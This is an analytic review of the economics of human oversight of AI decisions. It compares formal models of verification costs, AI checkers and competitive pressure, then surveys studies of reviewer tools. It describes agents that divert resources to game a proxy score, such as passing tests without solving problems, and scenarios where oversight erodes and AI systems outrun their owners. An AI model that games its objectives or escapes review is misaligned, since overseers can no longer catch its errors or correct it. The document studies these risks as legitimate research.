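If reviewers catch half the errors, a $2.00 check pays for itself only when an error costs the firm more than $80 at an error rate of 5%, or more than $400 at 1%. Even if the machine got every decision wrong, each error would have to cost more than $4.00. A shop that lets a model choose which customer photographs to display might lose a dollar on a bad choice, in which case a check would never pay for itself. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) works out the cheapest way to use a limited number of reviews. Reviewers take the cases where a check saves the most and stop when another check would save nothing, even if they have time left.

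As cheap computing adds decisions like these, the share of decisions that people review falls much faster than the share of money at stake in those they review. Suppose people check all 10,000 insurance claims in a market each day, and firms then start making 990,000 unreviewed decisions a day about photographs. The share of decisions reviewed falls from 100% to 1%. But if an error costs $500 on a claim and $1 on a photograph, the reviewed decisions still account for 83% of the money at stake. A falling review rate is therefore weak evidence that firms are giving up control, unless we know which decisions make up the total.

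Small decisions can still matter together. If the machine makes the wrong choice on 5% of the photographs, the daily loss is $49,500. Checking every photograph would cost $1.98 million and recover only half of that loss, but a few hundred checks might reveal a fault that affects thousands of photographs. A decision can also be small for the firm but large for somebody else. If a marketplace wrongly closes a trader's account, it may lose only a few dollars in fees, so under the firm's rule the decision is too small to check, even though the trader loses a month's income.

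## What do published formal models assume and conclude?

Three papers from 2026 formalise parts of the cost-share argument, but none contains all of it. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, machine costs fall while checking stays expensive, but firms stop checking a task when the check costs more than a fixed budget, whatever its share of the total. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) assumes that human effort grows with every decision and leaves out rival firms. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), competing firms can pay to verify what their AI agents do, but the firms are identical, so none undercuts the others by skipping verification. An online argument about *Gradual Disempowerment* does include such rivals, but its two toy examples put no price on a single check.

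### A budget for each check

Catalini and colleagues line up all tasks in the economy from 0 to 1, with the hardest to automate at the end. Each task *i* has two costs. The cost to automate it is

*c*ₐ(*i*) = *i* / *K*

where *K* is the available computing multiplied by the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. The cost to verify it is

*c*ₕ(*i*) = *w* × *t*(*i*) / *S*

where *w* is the wage, *S* is the verifier's experience, and *t* is the time it takes for the truth about the result to come out. That time is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. The verification cost is therefore broader than the review cost *h*, which counts only the reviewer's minutes. Somebody who spends three minutes approving a ten-year loan stays answerable for it for ten years, and the formula treats that as an expensive check.

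A firm automates a task if the cost of automating it, *c*ₐ, is below the wage. It can afford to check the result if the cost of human verification, *c*ₕ, is below the verification budget *B*, the most it will pay for safety on that task. The "verifiable share" is the fraction of tasks that pass both tests. The "measurability gap" is the fraction that pass the automation test minus the fraction that pass the verification test. The gap can be negative if people could check many tasks that machines can't yet do cheaply.

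As computing (*K*) grows, more tasks pass the automation test, until all of them do. But *K* doesn't appear in the verification test, so cheaper machines never lead a firm to stop checking a task it already checks. The tasks that go unchecked are newly automated ones that were always too expensive to check.

This has little to do with review's share of costs, as an invented example shows. Suppose a person would charge $10 to do any task, a check costs $10 times the task's number, and the budget is $4.00. An insurance claim is numbered 0.2, so its check costs $2.00, as in the running example. Checking any task numbered above 0.4 would exceed the budget.

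| Machine cost of the claim | Tasks worth automating | Automated and checked | Automated and unchecked | Review's share of the claim's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 40% | 40% | 0% | 28.6% |
| $4.00 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 33.3% |
| $2.00 | 100% | 40% | 60% | 50.0% |
| $0.20 | 100% | 40% | 60% | 90.9% |
| $0.02 | 100% | 40% | 60% | 99.0% |

Unchecked work grows only while machines are taking over new tasks, before the machine cost of the claim falls to $2.00. After that, review's share of the claim's cost rises from 50% to 99%, and nothing else changes. The firm checks the claim in every row.

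Catalini and colleagues discuss liability and insurance as things that raise the budget *B*, but their core model takes *B* as given, and that assumption matters a great deal. A sensible firm would set its budget for a check at what the check saves it. With the values in the last section, that is $5.00 for a machine that errs 2% of the time and $1.00 for one that errs 0.4% of the time. So if cheaper computing also made the machine more accurate, the budget would shrink and the firm would eventually stop checking claims too.

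They call the damage from unchecked work a "Trojan Horse" externality and measure it as

(1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × agent labour

where alignment is a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the agents follow human intent, and the verifiable share is now a fraction of the work that firms have automated. If alignment is 0.9 and people can check 40% of that work, the leak is 10% of the other 60%, or 6% of everything the agents do. An example is software that passes every test but contains a hidden vulnerability. The leak uses up real resources, so the model subtracts it from what the economy could otherwise consume or invest.

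### Fewer experienced reviewers

Cheaper machines can still end existing checks in this model, by a slower route. People become good reviewers by doing routine work, and automation takes that work away. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". In their simplified version, the long-run stock of experience is

*S* = (routine work + simulated practice) / *d*

where *d* is now the rate at which skills fade. If automation halves routine work and nobody adds simulated practice, experience eventually halves and every check costs twice as much. In the example above, the check on the claim would then cost $4.00, which uses up the whole budget, so the firm would stop. Only 20% of tasks would still get a check.

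Here the check itself gets more expensive, whereas in the cost-share argument it stays at $2.00 and looks large only because computing is cheap. As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. That finding fits the theory's first step, but it doesn't show whether those workers would have made good reviewers.

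In the "verification cost disease", a check costs more when a more experienced reviewer does it, because reviewers' pay rises faster with experience than their speed does. If the wage rises with experience *S* as *S*^ζ, where ζ (zeta) is above one, the cost of a check is proportional to *S*^(ζ − 1). For example, with ζ at 1.5, a reviewer with twice the experience takes 1.5 minutes instead of three but earns $113 an hour instead of $40, so the check costs $2.83 instead of $2. This effect would exist even if computing never got any cheaper. In Baumol's model, by contrast, the quintet's wages rise because factory workers become more productive.

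The two mechanisms don't fit together well. If reviewers' pay follows this formula, a loss of experience makes checks cheaper, because pay falls faster than speed does. Catalini and colleagues avoid the contradiction by holding the wage fixed when they analyse the loss of experience. They also suggest that wages would rise as experts became scarce, which would make checks more expensive, but they leave wages outside the model.

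Reviewers' work also speeds up automation, because developers can use each correction as a labelled example to train the next system. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". Experts as a group might do better to withhold their knowledge, but any expert who refuses loses the fee to somebody else who knows the same things. The machine cost of a decision may therefore fall partly because of human review, whereas in the cost-share argument it falls independently.

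### AI as the reviewer

Cheap computing does replace human review directly in one of the paper's equations. If a firm lets AI check AI, it pays whichever is lower, the human cost or the computing cost:

min(*w* × *t* / *S*, ξ / *K*)

where ξ (xi) is the amount of computing that a check takes. As *K* grows, the second term falls towards zero, so at some point it undercuts any reviewer, whether or not the firm has rivals.

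To represent their warning that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, Catalini and colleagues multiply the speed at which agents drift from human intent by a penalty that they assume is much larger than one. In their model, alignment settles at

*T* / (*T* + η × gap)

where *T* is the time people spend on steering and verifying, η (eta) is how fast agents drift, and the gap is the measurability gap when it is positive. Suppose *T* is 0.1, η is 0.1 and the gap is 0.6. Alignment then settles at 63%. With a penalty of ten it settles at 14%.

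The size of the penalty is a guess, and the conclusion depends on it. A firm could also reduce the penalty by buying its checker from a different developer. AI checkers also narrow the measured gap, and if they closed it completely, the formula would give no drift, however large the penalty. The warning only makes sense if the gap is based on what people can verify for themselves, which a firm that relied on AI checkers would have stopped measuring.

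Catalini and colleagues also expect firms to verify too little because they share the benefits. A firm that works on verification produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that others can use. In the paper's equation, each firm adds effort until the cost of a little more equals

ϑ × (1 − alignment) × agent labour × the extra share of work that becomes verifiable

where ϑ (theta) is the fraction of the total harm that the firm itself pays for. If an insurer bears $500 of a $5,000 loss, ϑ is 0.1, and if the cost of extra effort rises in a straight line, the insurer makes about a tenth of the effort that would be best for everyone.

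Agent labour appears in the equation as a multiplier, so firms that run more agents have more reason to verify. Taken alone, this implies that cheaper machines should increase spending on verification, contrary to the cost-share argument. Unchecked work can still rise, because each additional unit of verification effort costs more than the last, while the number of agents grows with computing.

The paper forecasts that firms will keep paying for expert review where mistakes are costly to them, as in health care, finance and defence, and will go without it where the harm is spread thinly or the penalties are weak. The best reviewers may end up in a few large companies that can afford to insure results.

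### Human effort that grows with the task

Liang asks how much human effort a task needs as it gets larger. A task consists of *E* small decisions, and a fraction ν (nu) of them are "novel", meaning that the agent can't guess what the person wants. People spend effort on specifying what they want, checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the task into pieces. Each kind of effort costs a constant amount per decision on average, so total human effort is

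*H* = (ν + checking + correcting + dividing) × *E*

If any of the four terms is above zero, doubling the size of the task doubles the human effort. If all four are zero, the effort is the same for a task of any size. Liang's main conclusion is that there is no intermediate case, so better agents reduce the effort per decision, but total human effort still grows in proportion to the task until people become unnecessary.

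The conclusion depends on five assumptions, and Liang explains what would happen if each one failed.

| Assumption | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Decisions are independent of each other | One instruction could settle many decisions, so effort might grow somewhat more slowly than the task |
| Each decision is either novel or routine, in constant proportions | Agents would get some novel decisions right, but effort would still grow in proportion |
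| Checking means inspecting the output | Automatic tests or formal proofs could check a task of any size for the same effort |
| People know what they want in advance | People who work it out along the way have to stay involved throughout, while an agent with goals of its own would need no instructions |
| The agent doesn't learn during a task | Effort might grow only with the logarithm of the task's size |

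Liang calls the missing middle ground the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong. The third assumption matters most for review, and it already fails for much software and mathematics. For instance, when a program such as Lean checks an AI-written proof, no person has to inspect each step, though someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the right one.

Liang also simulated the model on tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions, with 50 runs for each size. Specifying a novel decision takes one unit of effort and correcting an error takes two. The simulated agents get 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right, except for the "high capability" agent, which gets 99% and 70% right and catches 80% of its own errors. The totals below are Liang's results for the largest tasks, and the breakdown follows from these settings.

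| Agent and task | Specifying | Checking | Correcting | Total effort per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% novel | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 30% novel | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| 80% novel | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.99 |
| 30% novel, high capability | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

In all four cases, effort grew almost exactly in proportion to the size of the task. This was nearly inevitable because the simulation adds up effort that is constant per decision. Liang acknowledges that the simulations don't prove the model. They are more useful for showing where the effort goes. Checking takes only 3% to 13% of it, and instructions and repairs take most of the rest. With these settings, a firm that stopped checking would save little and would no longer find the errors it now corrects.

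Liang lists several studies as consistent with the model, including a METR trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. The studies used tools from 2025 or earlier, and agents have improved a lot since then, so the results are weak evidence of how much effort people need now.

One of Liang's arguments for proportional effort underestimates how quickly better agents reduce the need for human checks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task without an error only 37% of the time, so somebody has to check its progress. To keep the chance of an error between checks below 20%, a person must check every 22 steps. Liang states that this frequency falls only slowly as agents improve, because each extra "nine" of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, say) takes about as much engineering as the last. But the interval is 223 steps at 99.9% and 2,231 at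 99.99%, so each extra nine divides the number of checks by about ten. If each nine takes the same amount of engineering, the checks needed for a task of a given length fall exponentially with the work that goes into the agent. Human effort on these checks could therefore fall about as fast as machine cost, unless each check takes longer because there is more to read.

Liang's model has no prices, but they can be added. Suppose a decision costs $2.00 in human effort and $2.00 in computing. If the firm switches to the high-capability agent on tasks that are 30% novel, human effort falls by 57%, to $0.86. If computing falls to two cents at the same time, human effort rises from 50% to 98% of the total cost. With these prices added, the model therefore shows the same rising human share as the cost-share argument, even though the agent saves more than half of the human effort.

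Yet this does not remove review, because the model has only one person, or one organisation of several people, and no rival that works without them. Far fewer people do the review, however. Liang calculates that the best team size for finishing a task of 5,000 decisions quickly falls from 100 people without AI to 18 with the best agents, because each person then produces more work for the others to fit together. Total human effort falls to about a tenth.

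A rival firm that used no people would do badly at Liang's longer tasks. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would fail at nearly two-thirds of its 100-step jobs, and customers would notice many of the failures. Even without liability or a label, firms therefore have a reason to keep people, but this reason disappears as agents become more reliable.

### Firms that verify their agents

Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, considers AI agents that waste their owners' resources. Each firm gives an agent some computing capacity, and the agent can put it to useful work or divert it to something its owner doesn't want, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The agent values the firm's profit but also values its "proxy score", the apparent achievement that it gets from diversion. In slightly changed notation, it diverts capacity *x* until

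*m* × *R* = ψ / (*b* + *x*)

where *R* is the extra profit from one more unit of useful work and *m* is the fraction of that profit which survives on average. ψ (psi) measures how much the agent wants the proxy score, and *b* is a constant.

If ψ is 2 and *b*, *m* and *R* are all 1, the agent diverts one unit. If useful work becomes more valuable and *R* rises to 1.25, diversion falls to 0.6. The market limits diversion in this way on its own. When agents divert a lot, firms have less for employees to do, so wages fall and each remaining unit of useful AI work earns more, which reduces diversion.

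Diversion by many agents also raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm, which weakens the discipline. If there is a 20% chance of losing half of all output, *m* falls to 0.9 and the agent in the example diverts 1.22 units instead of 1. It diverts more because the loss would reduce profits but not its proxy score. The two effects can produce two stable outcomes for the same economy, one with little diversion and one with a lot.

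In an extension, owners can pay for verification that reduces an agent's incentive to divert. Pinter finds that making every firm spend more on verification, with the same amount of AI capacity, doesn't necessarily make people better off, even though firms might be expected to buy too little because each ignores the effect of its own agents on the common risk. Better-behaved agents do more useful work, so firms want more employees, wages rise, and useful AI work becomes less profitable. In the example, suppose verification has the same effect as lowering ψ to 1.5, which alone would halve diversion from 1 unit to 0.5. If higher wages then push *R* down to 0.9, diversion rises back to 0.67, and a third of the improvement is lost.

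Moving money from AI capacity to verification works better if all firms do it together. For example, a firm with 10 units of capacity that loses 1 to diversion has 9 left for useful work. If it buys only 9.5 units and spends the savings on verification that halves the diversion, it still has 9, so output is the same and the common risk is lower. Pinter shows that a small coordinated shift like this can raise welfare. This is probably the most useful result in the three papers for anyone who wants to keep review, because it suggests that some of the money for review could come from computing that firms would otherwise waste.

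Pinter disagrees with Catalini and colleagues about whether firms verify too little, because their models treat wages differently. Catalini and colleagues hold wages fixed, so extra verification doesn't change the return on AI work. Pinter lets wages adjust, which removes part of the benefit of extra verification. Which assumption fits better depends on how many firms change their behaviour at once. A single insurer that hires more reviewers won't change the national wage, but a law that covers every firm might.

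Pinter's model can't show whether competition eliminates verification, because every firm is identical and faces the same prices. It also measures AI in units of capacity rather than decisions, so it has no cost per check to compare with a falling machine cost. Its results on investment also depend on the details of the economy. With one industry, firms buy too much AI capacity, but in an example with two industries, they buy too little in one of them. To estimate how serious diversion is, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central answers implied little diversion. This is weak evidence, particularly because the models were estimating how often systems like themselves misbehave.

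Pinter also describes two evolutionary models. Ely and Szentes (2025) treat AI as software that copies itself under natural selection, and Chassang (2026) studies whether agents aligned with human welfare survive in a population of interacting agents. In both, selection acts on the AI agents' goals, whereas the cost-share argument requires selection among firms based on whether they pay people to check AI decisions.

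### Two teams and one crux

One online commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* proposed a simple model of that kind of rivalry, with two teams of people and AI systems, A and B. Both start with people in charge, and whichever team has more power at the end of a week survives. The people in A ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible. The people in B ask for the same, provided they are sure to stay in charge. The commenter predicted that A would survive but its people would no longer be in charge.

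Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who is sceptical of the paper, asked why only one team could survive, and suggested looking at how much power B loses relative to A and whether the loss continues. Greenblatt then changed the example to two AI companies. Either one may start up to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely, and the one in front wins. If people already know how to build AI that does what its owners want, B's AI can compete as hard as A's and hand the winnings to its owners, so B wins almost half the time. If they don't, B spends a month on safety work, which succeeds half the time. B then wins only if it starts more than a month ahead, a one-in-three chance, and its safety work succeeds, so its overall chance of winning is one in six.

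For Greenblatt, the crux is whether safety is a perpetual or a one-time cost. The difference is large if the perpetual cost compounds. Suppose staying in charge makes B grow 1% less than A every week. B would be 59% of A's size after one year and 7% after five. If staying in charge instead took a tenth of B's resources once, B would be 90% of A's size at both points.

Human review is a perpetual cost because the firm pays $2.00 for every decision reviewed. The commenter who proposed the two teams expected such costs to last even if researchers worked out how to make AI follow instructions, because confirming that a particular system did so would still be expensive. Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* also disagree about whether such costs would last. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* mentions that they could, if aligning an AI system gets harder as the system becomes more capable and its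 work more complex.

A perpetual cost eliminates review only if it compounds. It does compound where firms grow by reinvesting their earnings and can't borrow. But where buyers respond to the dollar difference in price, a reviewing firm can pay its $2.00 forever and keep the same market share. So for review, the commenters' crux should also include whether this year's cost makes next year's worse.

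Catalini and colleagues model a similar race between two countries that each want more capable AI than the other. Each country's security equals its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If safety slows progress, both countries cut it to the minimum, though both would prefer that neither did. The model again treats the burden of safety as lost speed and doesn't include a price for a check.

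### One person and five AI workers

Another commenter compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month on workers. Company A employs one person for $5,000 and five AI workers for the other $5,000, while Company B has ten AI workers. The commenter thought investors would choose B, which would then cut its prices, take A's customers and bankrupt A, even if the AI workers did exactly as their owners asked.

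This is the closest of these examples to the cost-share argument, and it matches the running example if the person only supervises the five AI workers. A then gets half as much work for its money as B. If AI workers become ten times cheaper and A still needs one person for every five, A's team costs $5,500 and B's five AI workers cost $500, so the cost ratio rises from 2 to 11. Another tenfold fall in the price of AI workers raises it to 101. The ratios are the same for the firm that checks every decision.

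A could keep the ratio at 2 by spending half its money on people and half on AI, as in Baumol's case of constant budget shares. Each person would then supervise 50 AI workers instead of five after the first fall in price, and 500 after the second. A would survive in the sense that it would still employ a supervisor, but that person would have a hundredth as much time for each AI worker as before the price fell.

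Greenblatt argued that even if everyone quickly lost their jobs, some people would keep control if AI systems did what their owners wanted, and those people could cheaply support everyone else. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same point about owners, who could compete by letting their AI systems earn as much as possible without oversight and then keep the money. On this view, competition may remove the reviewer while the owner keeps control. The insurer's shareholders would still decide what happens to the profits, but no reviewer would be there to notice when the AI wrongly refused a claim.

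The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Mowshowitz expects every company and government to take people out of its decisions or lose to others that do, and expects many AI systems to stop having owners in any useful sense. Reviewers would lose their influence even earlier, because people have little reason to object to a decision they can't follow when they know their employer will replace them for slowing it down. This plausibly explains how review becomes a formality. But Mowshowitz doesn't estimate how much a firm loses by keeping its reviewers, which determines whether it has to give them up.

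In the discussion under that post, one of the paper's authors confirmed that they think people could lose power even if everyone had an AI that faithfully represented them. The author wasn't certain, and said it depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. The same question applies to firms that would all like to keep their reviewers but can't afford to be the only ones. If AI advisers made it easier for these firms to reach and enforce an agreement, competition would matter less.

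### How the models compare

A complete model of the cost-share argument would combine Liang's assumption of constant human effort per decision with a falling machine cost and rivals that can operate without people. It would also need to include buyers, because the last step of the argument depends on whether they respond to the difference between prices or to their ratio. The table compares what existing models assume about each of these.

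| Model | Cost of checking | Competition | What happens to human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalini and colleagues, human checkers | Wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ experience, compared with a fixed budget | None between firms that check and firms that don't | Continues where it fits the budget, while newly automated tasks go unchecked. Shrinks if reviewers lose experience |
| Catalini and colleagues, AI checkers | The cheaper of a person and computing | None needed | Ends when computing undercuts the person |
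| Liang | Constant human effort per decision | None | Persists, with less effort per decision as agents improve |
| Pinter | Each firm's spending on verification | Identical firms that face the same wages and prices | Persists, and isn't necessarily too low |
| Two teams | An unspecified cost of staying in charge | The more powerful team survives | Ends if the cost is perpetual and compounds, but can survive a one-time cost |
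| One person and five AI workers | A salary of $5,000 a month | Investors and customers prefer the cheaper firm | Ends when the firm goes bankrupt |

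## Can reviewer tools cut the minutes fast enough?

Reviewer tools probably can't cut review time fast enough to stop review's share of the cost from rising. But they may still cut it fast enough to keep review worth paying for, which requires a much smaller reduction.

If people keep checking the same fraction of decisions, human review's share of costs stays constant only when review cost falls by the same factor as machine cost. At a steady wage, this means the time per review must fall by that factor. If machine cost drops tenfold a year, a plausible rate for decisions of fixed difficulty, a three-minute check must take 18 seconds after one year and 1.8 seconds after two.

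Nobody can judge an insurance claim in 1.8 seconds, but the average time per decision can get that low if people stop looking at each one. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, or about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can hardly have read them all. The government estimates that 75,000 days of such work cost £20 million, or £267 a day. At that rate the check cost roughly £750, three-quarters of the total for sorting and checking.

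### Behind computing, ahead of errors

Suppose a tool halves review minutes every year, while machine cost starts at $0.20 and falls 90% every year. As before, reviewers catch half the errors, and each error they miss costs the firm $500.

| Year | Machine cost | Time per check | Review cost | Review cost share | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.20 | 3 minutes | $2.00 | 90.9% | 0.8% |
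| 1 | $0.02 | 90 seconds | $1.00 | 98.0% | 0.4% |
| 2 | $0.002 | 45 seconds | $0.50 | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| 3 | $0.0002 | 22.5 seconds | $0.25 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Even with the tool, computing gets cheaper relative to review by a factor of five every year, and by the third year review is nearly the whole cost. Yet the cost gap between the reviewing firm and its rival has shrunk from $2.00 to $0.25. A reviewed decision used to cost $2.20 and now costs 25 cents, so its price no longer has a floor of $2.00. If buyers respond to the difference in dollars, as in the earlier logit example, the reviewing firm's sales rise from 13.5% of its rival's to 78%. If they respond to the ratio, the tool doesn't keep the firm competitive, because its cost has gone from 11 times its rival's to 1,251 times.

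The cheaper check also pays for itself on smaller decisions. At an error rate of 1%, the $2.00 check was worth buying only if an error cost the firm more than $400, while the 25-cent check is worth buying if an error costs more than $50.

For a firm that reviews to avoid losses, review time has to fall as fast as the machine's error rate for review to keep paying, whatever the price of computing. If the machine gets 2% of decisions wrong and that rate halves every year, a three-minute check stops paying in the second year, when the error rate reaches 0.5%. With the improving tool, review still pays in the third year, because the error rate of 0.25% is above the break-even rate of 0.1%. If the error rate kept falling faster than review time, review would eventually stop paying even with the tool.

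Faster searching doesn't shorten every check, either. In Lijo's model, an error takes five minutes to find on average, and a tool that halves that time makes a more thorough search worthwhile. Putting the halved time into his formulas shortens the best check from 12.3 minutes to 7.9 if the machine errs 10% of the time, but only from 4.3 to 3.9 if it errs 2% of the time. At 1%, the best check gets longer, from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because checking was barely worthwhile before. In all three cases, the share of decisions that are still wrong after the check falls by half, from 0.85% to 0.42%. Easier checking therefore reduces escaped errors straight away, unlike a more accurate machine.

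Firms want shorter reviews partly because review time limits how much AI can speed up their work. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, an expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. Lijo points out that if people review every output, even a perfect, instant AI couldn't make the job more than 3.7 times faster. Halving the review time would double that limit.

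### Evidence and confidence

Most reviewer tools shorten the search for evidence. A tool might show an insurance reviewer the clause and the photograph behind a ruling, so she doesn't have to search the file. But it can only point to evidence that exists. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that large codebases are too big for an agent or a person to read in full, so reviewers lack the evidence they need if the surrounding software hasn't recorded it.

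Tools can also show how confident the model is, so a reviewer knows where to look first. Ahuja measured the value of both features on the six kinds of financial document work described earlier, such as copying out a fund's terms, screening names against a list and sorting clients into regulatory categories. Four models did each task three times in each of three set-ups, which gave 5,093 answers to score. In the plain set-up, the model just did the task. In the citing set-up, it had to quote the passage behind each answer, state its confidence, and decline to answer if the document didn't settle the question. The self-checking set-up added a pass in which the model checked its answers against the source and corrected them.

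Ahuja then asked what share of the answers a person would have to inspect, starting with the least confident, to leave no more than 1% wrong. Ahuja set the stopping point on half the cases and tested it on the other half, much as a firm would have to set its policy on a pilot and apply it to new work.

| Set-up | Answers a person must check | Time the model took | Model and task pairs that stayed within the 1% limit |
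|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 9.70 seconds | 20 of 20 |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 11.89 seconds | 17 of 20 |
| Citations, confidence and self-checking | 44% | 22.14 seconds | 16 of 20 |

The plain set-up needs full review and stays within the limit because the reviewer has no basis for skipping anything. In the summary, Ahuja singles out self-checking as the set-up that broke the limit, but by Ahuja's own count the citing set-up broke it in three pairs and the self-checking one in four, and a difference of one pair means little. The citing and self-checking set-ups both save review time but add some risk.

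Citations and confidence scores didn't make the models more accurate. Overall accuracy was 96.2% in the plain set-up and 94.8% in the other two, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving came entirely from knowing which answers to check, and the confidence scores were a poor guide to that. Given one wrong answer and one right one, the citing models were less confident in the wrong one only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With perfect scores, a reviewer could have stayed within the limit by checking about 4% of the answers instead of 49%. Better confidence scores are therefore a more promising way to save reviewers' time than most alternatives, if developers can produce them.

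In the running example, where each check costs $2.00, reducing the share of answers that people check from 49% to 44% cuts the review cost from 98 to 87 cents per answer. If computing cost rises in proportion to the model's running time, self-checking saves more than it costs only when the machine cost without it is below about ten cents per answer. So cheap computing does help reduce review here. But Ahuja measured the share of answers that people check, and the minutes they spend may fall by less because the answers left for them are the doubtful ones.

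*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 119 radiologists at 12 German breast screening sites, who could choose to read scans with software that tagged some of them as normal. When they used the software, they spent a mean of 39 seconds on a tagged scan and 67 seconds on any other. Tagged scans made up 59% of the scans in the AI group, but by these figures only about 46% of the reading time. The researchers couldn't time radiologists who worked without the software, so nobody knows how much of the difference comes from the tag and how much from normal scans being easier to read.

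The same software also made some readings longer. If a radiologist saw nothing suspicious in a scan that the software rated as highly suspicious, the software showed an alert suggesting another look. These scans took a median of 99 seconds to read, against 30 for those with no tag or alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. A manager who judged the tool by minutes saved would have counted this worthwhile extra time against it.

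### Tests and second models

A test can replace reading. A programmer who wants to know whether a change breaks the payment page can find out faster by running the page than by studying the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by the time they spent on them, with 1 for the most. Running or trying out the code had a mean rank of 5.98 for changes written by people and 4.91 for changes written by AI. Reviewers of AI-written changes are thus moving effort towards the part of the job that software does most easily. The ranks are relative, so they don't show whether reviews got longer or shorter.

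Firms can also have a second model screen the work before a person sees it. This helps most if the second model finds different faults from the first. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), 52.2% of findings overlapped when both reviewers were the same model, compared with 37% to 46% when they were different models. A model from a different developer is therefore the better choice, though the same paper cites evidence that larger and more accurate models make increasingly similar mistakes.

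Using a second model to check the first can waste money if the first is already good. When Lijo had a cheap model draft financial briefs and a stronger one check them, the pair cost 2.2 times as much as the stronger model working alone and took 3.2 times as long. The stronger model checked every line of 20 drafts and made no corrections because the drafts had no errors.

People also have to find out how reliable the screening model is. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) studies a related task, measuring a model's accuracy with as few human judgements as possible. An AI judge can supply many of the judgements, but people must first label enough examples to learn how often the judge is wrong. On one benchmark, using an AI judge reduced human labelling in only 6 of 56 pairings of model and judge. Several judges too often marked wrong answers as right. Cheaper computing would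 make more AI judgements affordable, but it wouldn't reduce the human labelling needed to calibrate them.

### Reviewers against the clock

The clearest controlled measurement of reviewers' time comes from debt cases. When a company sues over a debt and the defendant doesn't respond, a court can rule by default, and someone has to check that the papers meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then had each one check 12 cases of about 55 pages, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Students randomly assigned to the assisted group also saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, with the supporting passages quoted and highlighted in the file.

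The assisted students took 25.9% less time per requirement, about 37 seconds instead of 49, and their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher. They saved 30% to 34% of the time on four requirements that involved searching several pages for a fact, such as the date of the last payment. They saved 7% where the evidence was in one known place and 18% where they had to work out whether the debt's chain of ownership was complete, but both smaller savings could be due to chance. Worledge and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting cut the time by 30% and AI summaries saved none. This is probably because a careful reader still has to check a summary against the original, while a highlight takes her straight to the relevant passage.

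These students were new to the work, so experienced staff might gain less. Staff at the Los Angeles court that took part in the project also spend only about four minutes on a case, which leaves less time to save. But the tool ran on GPT-4.1, which is far behind current models.

A 26% saving would cut the $2.00 check to $1.48 and the break-even error rate from 0.8% to 0.6%, which would help any firm near the threshold. It would barely reduce review's share of the cost. If machine cost falls tenfold a year, it falls by 26% in about seven weeks, which would return review's share to its previous level.

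Tools may save more time on longer reviews. In *FactReview* (2026), ten graduate students with reviewing experience assessed 36 research papers, with or without a tool that extracts a paper's claims, links them to evidence and runs the code. With the tool, the average review time fell from 95.6 to 24.8 minutes and the number of known problems found per paper rose from 5.6 to 9.4, for $3.20 of computing. At $40 an hour, the 71 minutes saved are worth $47. The tool's developers ran this test on few people, so the 74% saving may not carry over. Even if it did, it would offset only seven months of the fall in machine cost, which drops tenfold each year.

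Some tools make reviews slower. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), paid raters judged whether AI-written sentences were true, concentrating on cases where an AI fact-checker was unsure. Every form of help tested made the task take longer. Raters who saw only search results took the longest, possibly because they read them carefully. Showing selected quotations as well raised accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%, but this benefit disappeared in a later round with more practised raters. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* reports a randomised trial at Meta in which reviewers who were shown AI-written fixes alongside the code spent 5.5% longer looking at each change. Collapsing the fixes out of view removed the delay.

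The tool described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) was meant for the programmers who answer review comments, so reviewers had been reading material they didn't need.

Reviewers' own impressions are more favourable. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the question, 68% thought AI had made their reviews faster and 11% thought it had made them slower. Such impressions can be badly wrong. Programmers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed-up by about 40 percentage points, according to Lijo. Developers who used AI for review also found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume, probably because those with the most to review are the most likely to try such tools. Changes are also getting bigger. In the same survey,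 60% saw oversized changes more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 13% saw them less often.

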